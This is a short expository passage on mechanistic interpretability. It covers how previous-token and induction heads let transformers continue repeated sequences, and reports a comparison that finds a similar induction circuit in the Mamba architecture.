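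Olsson and colleagues altered their transformers so that each token's key could include information from the token before it, which a previous-token head normally supplies. One-layer models then improved suddenly, which they had not done before, and two-layer models improved earlier than usual. In 2025, Junxuan Wang and colleagues published a comparison of transformers with Mamba, an architecture that updates a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens. They found an induction circuit with a similar structure in Mamba, although Mamba stores each token's information one position later.

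Training on text thus seems to explain why these models have some way of continuing a repeated sequence, while the architecture explains why an ordinary transformer needs two heads in series to do it.
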